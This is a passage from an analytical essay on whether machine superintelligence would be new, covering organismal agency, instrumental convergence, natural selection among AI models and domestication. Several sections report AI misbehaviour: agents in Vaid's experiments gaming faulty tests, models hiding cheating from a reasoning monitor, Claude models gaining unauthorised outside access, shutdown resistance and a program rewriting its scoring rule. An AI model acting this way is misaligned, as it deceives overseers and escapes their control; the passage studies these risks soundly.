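The history of the gorillas also fits the cultural account. People with modern brains have lived in Africa for around 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they posed no serious danger to gorillas. The gorillas' fate came to depend on humans only in the last two centuries or so, as guns, logging roads and growing towns spread. The difference in brains was there all along, so it can't have been enough to give humans control. Bostrom's comparison therefore rests on one lineage of apes, and on a very recent part of its history. This one case shows that a species can lose control of its future to a cleverer relative without either of them having planned it, but it can't show how often intelligence leads to control or how large a lead it takes.

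## Whether a machine can have goals of its own

People cleared the gorillas' forests because they wanted timber, farmland and meat. A machine would also have to pursue goals before its intelligence could put humans in the gorillas' position. Bostrom thinks a machine could have goals of its own. Some biologists and philosophers of biology reply that a computer program has none and only serves its makers' goals. The two sides disagree partly because they use the words "agent" and "autonomous" differently.

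### Two meanings of autonomy

Bostrom calls a general superintelligence an autonomous agent because it could take the initiative and make its own plans. This is agency in the sense of planning, regardless of where the goal came from. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig set a looser standard in the best-known AI textbook. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on artificial life, also mentions a loose sense of "autonomous" that covers most programs built on language models, because they have some control over how they act.

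An agent in the organismal sense is a system that builds and maintains itself and can act for its own continued existence. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. An agent can be the source of an activity without supplying the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with small movements of its wings.

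The condition about individuality is hard to apply to AI. A bacterium sets its own boundary by making a membrane, but people decide what counts as part of a robot, much as they decide whether a desk lamp belongs to the "workplace". With a language model, it is even less clear what the individual would be. It could be the file of weights, one running copy, or ten thousand copies working on the same job.

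In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) writes that philosophers have tended to start from deliberate human action, which makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. Biologists who write about agency usually start with the cell.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The organismal sense owes much to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network running and give it a boundary. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into enzymes and membranes only because the cell keeps its interior in the right chemical state. The membranes help maintain that state by letting nutrients in and waste out. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machinery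 and walls.

Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, uses bacteria to show how such a system can have goals. Many bacteria swim with rotating threads called flagella. When the flagella turn together, they form a propeller and the cell swims in one direction. When they don't, it tumbles at random. As the cell swims, it senses whether the sugar around it is increasing. If so, it keeps going, but if the sugar decreases, it tumbles until it happens to point in a better direction. A bacterium can travel a long distance towards food this way without a plan or a nervous system.

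A thermostat also responds to a measurement, so feedback alone doesn't give a system goals of its own. For Thompson, the difference is that sugar is food only for something that has to eat. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or die, so more sugar is better for it. A warm room is better for the people in it, but not for the thermostat.

Thompson thinks that a system must produce itself to have goals of its own, but that self-production is not enough. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that produce their own membranes and repair them when they break. The bubbles have no metabolism, though, and cannot respond to changing conditions as a bacterium does. He therefore also requires adaptivity, a system's ability to monitor its own state and act differently when conditions get worse.

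None of this excludes machines by definition. *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes a passage in which Maturana and Varela wrote of an "autopoietic machine" without saying what it had to be made of. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that their definition of agency isn't restricted to living organisms. But current AI doesn't meet that definition. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own.

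### Jaeger on algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, calls superintelligence an unrealistic myth and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms: where their goals come from, how they relate to their hardware, and what sort of world they deal with.

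An organism makes itself, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A program gets its goals from people, even when it chooses its own subtasks. It also doesn't have to do anything to persist, since its owners can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

Even if all this is true, it may not limit what a machine can do. Hunger motivates people effectively although nobody chose to have it, and the bacterium's swimming also came from outside the bacterium, through natural selection. Jaeger could answer that a programmer, unlike natural selection, wants something, and that swimming towards sugar benefits the bacterium itself. These differences affect whose interests the behaviour serves, but not how effective it is.

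Jaeger points out that engineers separate hardware from software so that one computer can run many programs, whereas cells have no such separation. DNA carries the code for the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after folding in a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger says that to match this, an algorithm would have to produce its own hardware to suit its own goals, which would require much more adaptable materials than engineers have.

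A self-producing machine might not need new materials, because it could use factories. If AI systems ever ran their own supply chain, their software would direct the production of the hardware it runs on. That is roughly the loop Jaeger finds in the cell, though spread across several continents. Such a supply chain is a long way off, but the obstacle looks practical, and Jaeger needs a difference that more engineering couldn't remove. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, he also argues that although a computer can simulate self-producing systems, every such simulation must leave out some of what an organism can do.

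Jaeger also expected algorithms to depend on people for their effects on the world. *From Text to Life* gives a reason to doubt this, since language-model agents with web access can learn to operate other software, and much of human society runs on software.

Jaeger's remaining point matters most for Bostrom because it is a prediction about what machines will be unable to do. In what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, every problem is well defined. In chess, for example, the rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger thinks algorithms are confined to small worlds, so they may beat people at chess or long proofs but can't compete at tasks that need common sense or a tolerance of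 ambiguity.

This prediction has not held up well. A request to make a letter sound less rude has no precise target and no finite list of moves, and language models handle such requests every day. Jaeger writes that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings, yet these models can explain puns. He would say that they only mimic people who understand the joke. He may be right, but he would then be defending only his view of what happens inside the machine and giving up his prediction about what it can do.

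Jaeger's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of general intelligence. He adopts a list of seven abilities from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat, including the ability to set and adjust one's own goals. By this definition, a machine that can't have its own goals lacks general intelligence, however well it does everything else. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so Jaeger's conclusion doesn't apply to it unless having no goals of its own would make a machine perform worse.

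### The uses of an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, try to prove that it would. Their argument is about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. The same object can afford many things. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and an engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument has four steps:

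1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. A program works by deduction from categories and rules that it already has.
4. A program therefore can't find uses that its categories and rules don't already imply, so no program can have general intelligence.

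In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue more formally that set theory does not apply to affordances and that affordances therefore can't be listed.

Roli and colleagues argue that putting the program in a robot doesn't help. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it may discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way of knowing that these properties are useful and that the block's ability to move left is not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also gets no sign of progress until it succeeds.

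Roli and colleagues are probably right that nobody could list every use of an engine block. But people don't have such a list either. Someone who cracks a coconut on one for the first time works it out from what they know about hard edges and brittle shells. Roli and colleagues admit that a program could do the same if it had the relevant facts and rules, but object that a programmer would have had to supply those. The question is then whether a program can have enough general knowledge to work out uses its builders never thought of.

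The fixed categories attributed to programs are also less restrictive than they sound. A language model may have a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 words and word fragments, but these can form 10^100 different strings of twenty, including descriptions of uses that nobody has thought of. Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only those their design allows. A person with sticky tape and a cutter can go beyond the design, but a vocabulary older than Lego is enough to describe cutting up the bricks and taping them together.

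Bacteria pose a further difficulty for the argument, because they also have a fixed repertoire. Thompson says they can detect around fifty chemicals. A single bacterium can't normally learn to detect a new one, although its descendants may evolve the ability. If a fixed repertoire rules out true agency, then bacteria don't seem to have it either. Roli and colleagues say that even bacteria must have some capacity to exploit new opportunities, because evolution started from them. But that capacity may belong to the lineage rather than to any one cell.

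Roli and colleagues also use mathematics as an example. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, described his work as stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and they think no algorithm can have such flashes of insight. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, so either those proofs needed no insight or a program can have it. Roli and colleagues could still say that people chose the problems, but that objection is about goals, not ability.

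The paper also claims that an AI system's actions, unlike an organism's, do not arise from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model has gigabytes of such history in the weights it learned in training. This seems fair if "history" means memory. But Roli and colleagues mean a history in which a system's earlier states produced and maintained its present one, and a model's weights don't maintain themselves.

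Roli and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that perhaps nobody could distinguish a sophisticated mimic from a true agent by its behaviour. In that case, they say, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account still explains organisms better than its rivals do. That could well be true, but the objection limits how much the argument matters for Bostrom, because a better explanation of organisms doesn't reassure someone worried about what a machine will do.

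They also compare the limits of algorithms to the incompleteness that Kurt Gödel proved in arithmetic, and remark that statements number theory can neither prove nor disprove are exceedingly rare in practice. If the abilities that algorithms lack are as rare, lacking them might hardly limit a superintelligence. They restrict their claim to systems equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so a computer made of living cells might get around the limits. They find this worrying, because a system that really chose its own goals might be beyond human control.

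### Whether narrow goals can grow into general ones

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) accept that machines can have beliefs and desires in a thin sense that involves no feelings. They define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, because better beliefs make it easier for a machine to get what it desires but don't give it any desires.

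They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can guide behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it can turn into a desire for the lettuce in front of it. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, has a much less productive desire, which is only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It does not try to persuade people to play, as it would if it wanted to win chess matches.

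Looking out of the window can correct a mistaken belief that it is raining, but observation can't correct a desire in the same way. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that an agent can get new desires only from those it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero's desire to win can lead to the narrower desire to move a particular pawn, but getting better at chess won't make it want paperclips. Jebari and Lundborg take this to rule out a scenario they find in Bostrom's 2014 book, in which a specialised system spontaneously becomes a general agent as its abilities grow.

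This seems right about AlphaZero, but it can be hard to tell a narrow goal from one that only looks narrow because the agent knows so little. Someone whose only goal is to win tomorrow's chess game may go to bed early, avoid alcohol and study the opponent's past games. Jebari and Lundborg describe a machine that has to produce pig iron from ore and seems specialised until it learns that there is ore under people's homes. They count its goal as productive from the start, along with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. "Productive" then covers any goal that would lead to wide-ranging behaviour once the agent knew enough. This makes the claim that unproductive goals stay unproductive nearly true by definition, and a developer can't use it to work out which goals are unproductive.

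The outside influence is also easy to supply. Jebari and Lundborg thought that only someone who wanted to create a general agent would be likely to build the iron machine. AI companies now want to create general agents. They train single models on many kinds of task, and a user can give such a model a broad goal by typing a sentence. Jebari and Lundborg have probably ruled out one way for a general agent to arise, but companies can create one in another way. Jebari and Lundborg don't suggest that the danger has gone away, and they conclude that monitoring and guiding AI development is feasible and desirable.

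### Hossaini's warning about self-sustaining machines

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) agrees with Jaeger that current AI lacks organismal agency, but fears that machines could acquire it. He thinks such agency is a nearer threat than superintelligence, since evolution produced agency in bacteria long before it produced anything very intelligent.

Hossaini's examples show that apparently clever behaviour can require little thought. Bees can solve numerical tasks by flying past the targets in a particular way, and researchers reproduced this behaviour with an artificial network of four neurons. In 1998 a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that if a robot like that could also fuel itself and make its own replacements, it could spread as zebra mussels do and cause widespread harm.

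He wants engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and audits of the energy that digital systems use, in case something is already sustaining itself. Inspectors can measure energy use more easily than a machine's values. Taken literally, though, a ban on harvesting energy would cover solar-powered calculators, so a workable rule would have to apply only to machines that both fuel and reproduce themselves.

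That combination is a good reason to doubt that the threat is nearer. A bacterium copies itself from fairly simple chemicals around it. To copy itself, a robot would need motors, batteries and chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. AI systems have become much better at planning in the past few years, but no robot has started to reproduce in the wild.

Hossaini's example of smallpox, which he says does great harm without intelligence, also undermines his emphasis on energy. Smallpox is a virus, and by his own account viruses are inert outside cells and not alive. Yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century by using their cells to copy itself. A harmful program could similarly spread by using other people's computers and electricity, without any metabolism of its own. The comparison shouldn't be taken too far, because biological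 language for AI can mislead, as Nugen warns in *Darwin in the machine*. Whether copies of a program would evolve a drive to preserve themselves depends on how natural selection would act on them.

### Planners with nothing at stake

Bostrom answers the claim that machines can't have goals of their own by arguing that a machine can pursue a goal even if the goal is arbitrary. In his 2003 paper, he points out that an agent judges its options, including the option of changing its goals, by the goals it has at the time. A machine that wanted paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it came to want something else, so it would have a reason to keep its goal. It would defend the goal even though it had not chosen it and did not benefit from it.

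By the same logic, the machine would usually have a reason to stay in existence, since it can't make paperclips once it has been destroyed. But it would value survival only as a means of making paperclips, so if a better paperclip machine were ready to take over, the old one would have no reason to resist being scrapped. Bostrom applies his argument only to machines with a clearly identifiable top goal, which current AI models may not have.

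Price's imagined automated furniture factory is an example of what people worried about AI call "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals. If it can do harm without a sense of the sublime, by the same logic it can do harm without a stake in its own survival. But it couldn't be dumb in every respect, because it would have to discover that the resources were useful, find a way to get them, and deal with the people who tried to stop it. Roli and colleagues deny that a program could improvise like this, so Price still needs evidence that one could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence of planning without self-maintenance. It examines four security tests in which Claude models, working on tasks that people had set, gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

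The argument that a superintelligence would be something new depends on its having agency in the planning sense. Organismal agency couldn't make it new, because bacteria have had that for more than three billion years, and a machine that acquired it would be more like earlier life. The table shows what is unusual about the machine Bostrom describes.

| | Plans in pursuit of a goal | Builds and maintains itself |
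|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | No | Yes |
| Crow | To some extent | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Chess computer | Only in chess | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | In practically every field | Not necessarily |

Until people built computers, every individual that could plan was an organism that had to keep itself alive. A powerful planner with no stake in its own survival would therefore be new in the history of life. If Jaeger is right that machines can't have such a stake, his objection supports the claim that superintelligence would be new, although he thinks nobody will build it with present methods.

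Chess computers are a better precedent than companies or governments for a planner with no stake in its own survival. Companies and governments make plans and aren't organisms, but they consist of people who have a great deal to lose, and they usually try hard to survive. Chess computers look many moves ahead, and losing does them no harm. This suggests that planning without a stake in survival is already decades old, in a very narrow form, so a superintelligence would be new in how widely it could plan.

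## Whether natural selection would shape machine minds

A chess computer has nothing at stake partly because, unlike every earlier mind, it has no ancestors that had to survive. Natural selection built the nervous systems of bees, crows and people over hundreds of millions of years, and even a sheepdog's mind is a wolf's mind that breeders have altered. A machine superintelligence would therefore be new in its origin. But selection can act without genes or cells. If it acts on AI systems, they could end up with much the same drives as animals, and their different origin would matter less.

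### Zador and LeCun on unevolved machines

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines would have no drive to dominate people, because they don't come from natural selection, which gives animals such drives. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) quotes LeCun's view that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. On this view, people who fear that a machine will seek power are projecting an ape's motives onto it.

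The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Bostrom's paperclip machine values its own survival for this reason. As Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro concluded in 2008 that AIs will strongly tend to preserve themselves unless designers build them not to.

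Zador and LeCun are probably right that a machine would not start with an animal's instincts, but it might still act as if it had them. A rabbit runs from a fox whether or not its survival serves any further purpose, whereas the paperclip machine would protect itself only so that it could make more paperclips. Selection could produce machines more like the rabbit. Language models could also pick up evolved motives from their training text, which was written by people who fear death and want status.

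### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction (inheritance).
3. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).

AI models meet all three, at least loosely. Companies offer many models, and customers adapt them further. A new model usually reuses its predecessor's code, data and training methods, and copying a model's weights carries over everything. Some models attract hundreds of millions of users, while others disappear within a year. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares this with the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Chrome's design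 spread further when Microsoft built Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

Selection of this kind acts between models, not inside one. Training mostly adjusts a single set of weights gradually rather than breeding from the best of many copies. Menezes (2016) makes a similar distinction between adaptation and evolution in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, arguing that training can produce structures too complex for anyone to understand, but need not give them the goal of persisting.

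Hendrycks justifies the three conditions with the Price equation, which separates selection from other causes of change:

Change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a variant leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its successors. The first term, the covariance between having the trait and leaving successors, measures selection. The second term covers changes in the trait as it passes on, including deliberate redesign.

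Suppose 20 out of 100 models flatter their users. Users like this, so each flatterer has three successors, while every other model has one. The flatterers' share rises from 20% to 43% (60 out of 140) through selection alone. If developers then retrain half of the flatterers' successors to stop, only 30 of the 140 still flatter, or 21%. Selection was just as strong, but redesign almost cancelled its effect. So we can't infer from Lewontin's conditions being met which traits selection will favour, or whether something else will outweigh it.

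### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that selection will favour selfish systems and that people will struggle to counteract this. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, even though it does not know that it is cheating the other bird.

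Hendrycks's argument starts with companies and armies under pressure to keep up with their rivals. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options. It therefore tends to do better, and other companies copy it. The same pressure weakens supervision, because a company that checks every decision is slower than one that doesn't. Systems that are hard to switch off also outlast systems that are easy to switch off. Selfish AIs can therefore spread even if nobody wants them. Once AIs design other AIs, Hendrycks expects several generations to pass within minutes, so a human lifetime could contain millions of them.

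He finds evidence for this in the history of AI. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect, but AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models picked up abilities that their makers had not predicted. Developers accepted less transparency at each step because performance improved. This history shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance. It doesn't show that their systems became more selfish, because a chess program that nobody can interpret still doesn't try to spread.

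Selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks doesn't expect this to protect people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable machine, just as ravens have little to offer us. Animals also help their relatives. By the standard rule, this help spreads only if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion still holds.) The relatedness between people and AIs is about zero, so no benefit would be large enough. But copies of one model are as closely related as two things can be, so the same mechanism could lead them to help each other.

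Whether natural selection would make AIs selfish depends largely on how broadly one uses the word "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A definition that includes automating jobs would also cover the power loom. Selfishness in this broad sense is almost bound to spread, because it includes being useful enough to replace people. It doesn't follow that machines will resist being switched off, which would require a much more specific trait.

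### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

Boudry wrote his reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, a philosopher more worried about AI than he was. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that those conditions are minimal and that Hendrycks draws his alarming conclusion from a narrower idea of natural selection, in which nobody guides the process.

To show how much the conditions leave open, they use a framework that the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations range from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Empires compete, and some grow at the expense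 of others, but they don't have offspring. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but don't mutate.

The table compares typical Darwinian evolution with AI development on the dimensions Boudry and Friederich discuss most.

| | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mutation and recombination, mostly in small steps | Largely redesign by engineers, sometimes in big leaps |
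| How traits spread | From parents to offspring | Also between companies that borrow each other's ideas |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on whether someone controls the selection. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, but people put down dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them, so most dogs are friendly. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are more like dogs, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

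Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems to be lethal. But an army wants a weapon that attacks the targets the army chooses, and a weapon that pursued its own interests would endanger its owner.

Hendrycks could answer that a market has no single breeder. Boudry and Friederich point to two competitive industries, aviation and nuclear power, that became safer over time. Airlines try to persuade passengers that they take safety seriously, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich grant that this result depends on conditions such as customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability laws. Airline passengers also want safety because they are at risk themselves. AI companies may lack this pressure from customers, since a company that hires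 a ruthless AI agent may profit while other people are harmed. Boudry himself attributes much of nuclear power's improvement to public fear of radiation, which came from outside the competition between operators.

AI developers also understand their products less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders knew nothing about genes until quite recently. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders still did the selecting.

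The comparison is weaker where breeders can't see what they are selecting. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Farmers in Asia have weeded rice fields by hand for centuries. They chose deliberately and with foresight which plants to pull, but the barnyard grass they missed came to look like rice. Developers who discard every model that misbehaves in tests might similarly favour models that misbehave only outside them.

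Boudry and Friederich discuss machines that hide their motives. They object that a machine must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness, so the argument may be circular. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers selecting effectively against it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this. The example of barnyard grass answers the first objection, since the weed has no motives at all. It is a weaker reply to the second, because farmers never controlled how the weed reproduced, whereas developers control which models get copied.

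Suppose that control ended, and AI systems copied themselves without supervision, with some variation, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection would then favour machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. This process, which they call "going feral", could start by accident or on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a military version, a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes their offspring. Boudry says Hendrycks's paper led him to take such scenarios more seriously. Friederich came to worry less about evolution but still worries about other AI catastrophes.

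### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Bad behaviour can also spread among AI systems without any system being copied more than another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that it could not complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

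In most experiments the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates and no record | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
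| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance was enough to start cheating. Of the 68 agents that received it while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

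Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round and 64 planted to submit honest code. Agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

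This is imitation rather than selection among models, because the weights never changed and agents that cheated left no more copies of themselves than agents that didn't. In the Price equation, fitness (w) is therefore the same for every agent and the selection term is zero, so all of the change comes from agents altering their behaviour.

One could instead treat the cheating tactic as the thing that varies and reproduces, as researchers on culture treat ideas. The tactic did spread, but agents inherited it poorly. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

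The experiments suggest how selection could begin. A company that chose models by how often their code passed the visible tests would have preferred the models that cheated to Claude Opus 5.5. If it then trained its next model on the accepted code, that model might learn to cheat too. Using hidden tests would push the company towards Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour, but cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that resembles the barnyard grass example. They used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

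### Whether one power could end competitive evolution

Natural selection requires competitors. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a possible future in which competition favors minds that do nothing but work, while minds that enjoy themselves, or have any experiences at all, gradually die out. He considers preventing this with a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a single superintelligent machine. A singleton could tax or ban ways of life that would otherwise outcompete others. Minds might still vary and copy themselves, but the singleton would decide which kinds multiplied, as a breeder does.

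A singleton would be a new kind of thing in the history of life. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that no organism has included all of life, except perhaps at the very beginning. Competition has shaped life ever since, so a singleton that could end competition would change how life evolves.

Boudry and Friederich think blind selection may be losing importance. People have smaller families and lose fewer children, control the breeding of their livestock, and increasingly design their institutions. Boudry and Friederich expect this trend to continue as intelligence increases, and they ask why superintelligent machines would leave their own development to a blind process when they could plan it.

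But many planners can together produce a result that none planned. Assadi's main example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Other groups had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen to end the foraging way of life. Those farmers had as much foresight as anyone alive today, but nobody could choose for humanity as a whole. Competing intelligent machines could be in the same position, even if each designed its successors with great care.

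Assadi calls such an outcome an evolutionary future and names three things that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so strong that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If humanity needs at least one of these to choose its future, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose each has a 40% chance of succeeding if those before it have failed. The chance that they all fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. For that chance to fall below 1%, each would need a nearly 79% chance of succeeding. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, but the calculation shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility.

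Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would work with humans to restrain any member trying to seize power. He admits that it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people.

Advanced AI might also make it easier to choose a future and keep to it. Assadi suggests that machines could preserve a society's values exactly, enforce its rules without ageing, and return to an earlier copy if their goals drifted. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time Earth may remain habitable.

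### Menezes's inert superintelligence

Menezes thinks that a superintelligence not subject to natural selection would eventually stop acting. The argument uses a puzzle in which a program slides eight numbered tiles around a small grid to put them in order. The program scores 100 − n for an ordered grid and −n for any other, where n is the number of moves. If two moves solve the puzzle, the best possible score is 98. But suppose the program can also rewrite the scoring rule to give every arrangement an infinite score. Moving the tiles could not raise the score any further, so the program changes the rule and leaves the tiles where they are.

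Menezes argues that people could not prevent this, because a superintelligence would by definition find a way around any protection they designed. An evolved superintelligence would not stop, since evolution eliminates lineages that do nothing to persist. A designed one might start an evolutionary process among other machines before it found its shortcut, and better protection of its scoring rule would give it more time to do so. Menezes therefore concludes that stronger protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

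The argument assumes that the machine would judge a rewritten scoring rule by the new rule. Bostrom's paperclip machine judges every change by the goals it already has, and an unsorted grid scores badly under the original rule. A machine whose goal was to put the tiles in order would leave the rule alone, while one whose goal was only a high score might rewrite it. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments acted more like the second kind, since they put getting a pass ahead of writing correct code.

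Even if Menezes is right about a single machine, its developers would not leave it idle. They could restore an earlier copy, and they would look for designs less likely to stop. Customers would switch to products that still worked. This kind of selection would remove inert machines early, so most machines in use would be ones that kept going.

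## The objection that the living world was already intelligent

The biologist Predrag Slijepcevic thinks that every organism is intelligent, that evolution is itself a way of gaining knowledge, and that bacteria have run a planet-wide intelligence for billions of years. He rejects the contrast between blind selection and planning, which Hendrycks and his critics both accept even though they disagree about how far natural selection will shape AI. If Slijepcevic is right, a machine superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had something like it.

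In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Machinocene*, Slijepcevic (2019) writes that Bostrom and Price think an autonomous machine superintelligence may be "a qualitatively new phenomenon" for humanity and the biosphere. He calls this a bold assumption and objects that such writers measure intelligence on a human scale, which leaves little room for other species. That part of his criticism is fair, since Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains and Price begins his Machinocene essay with "human-level intelligence".

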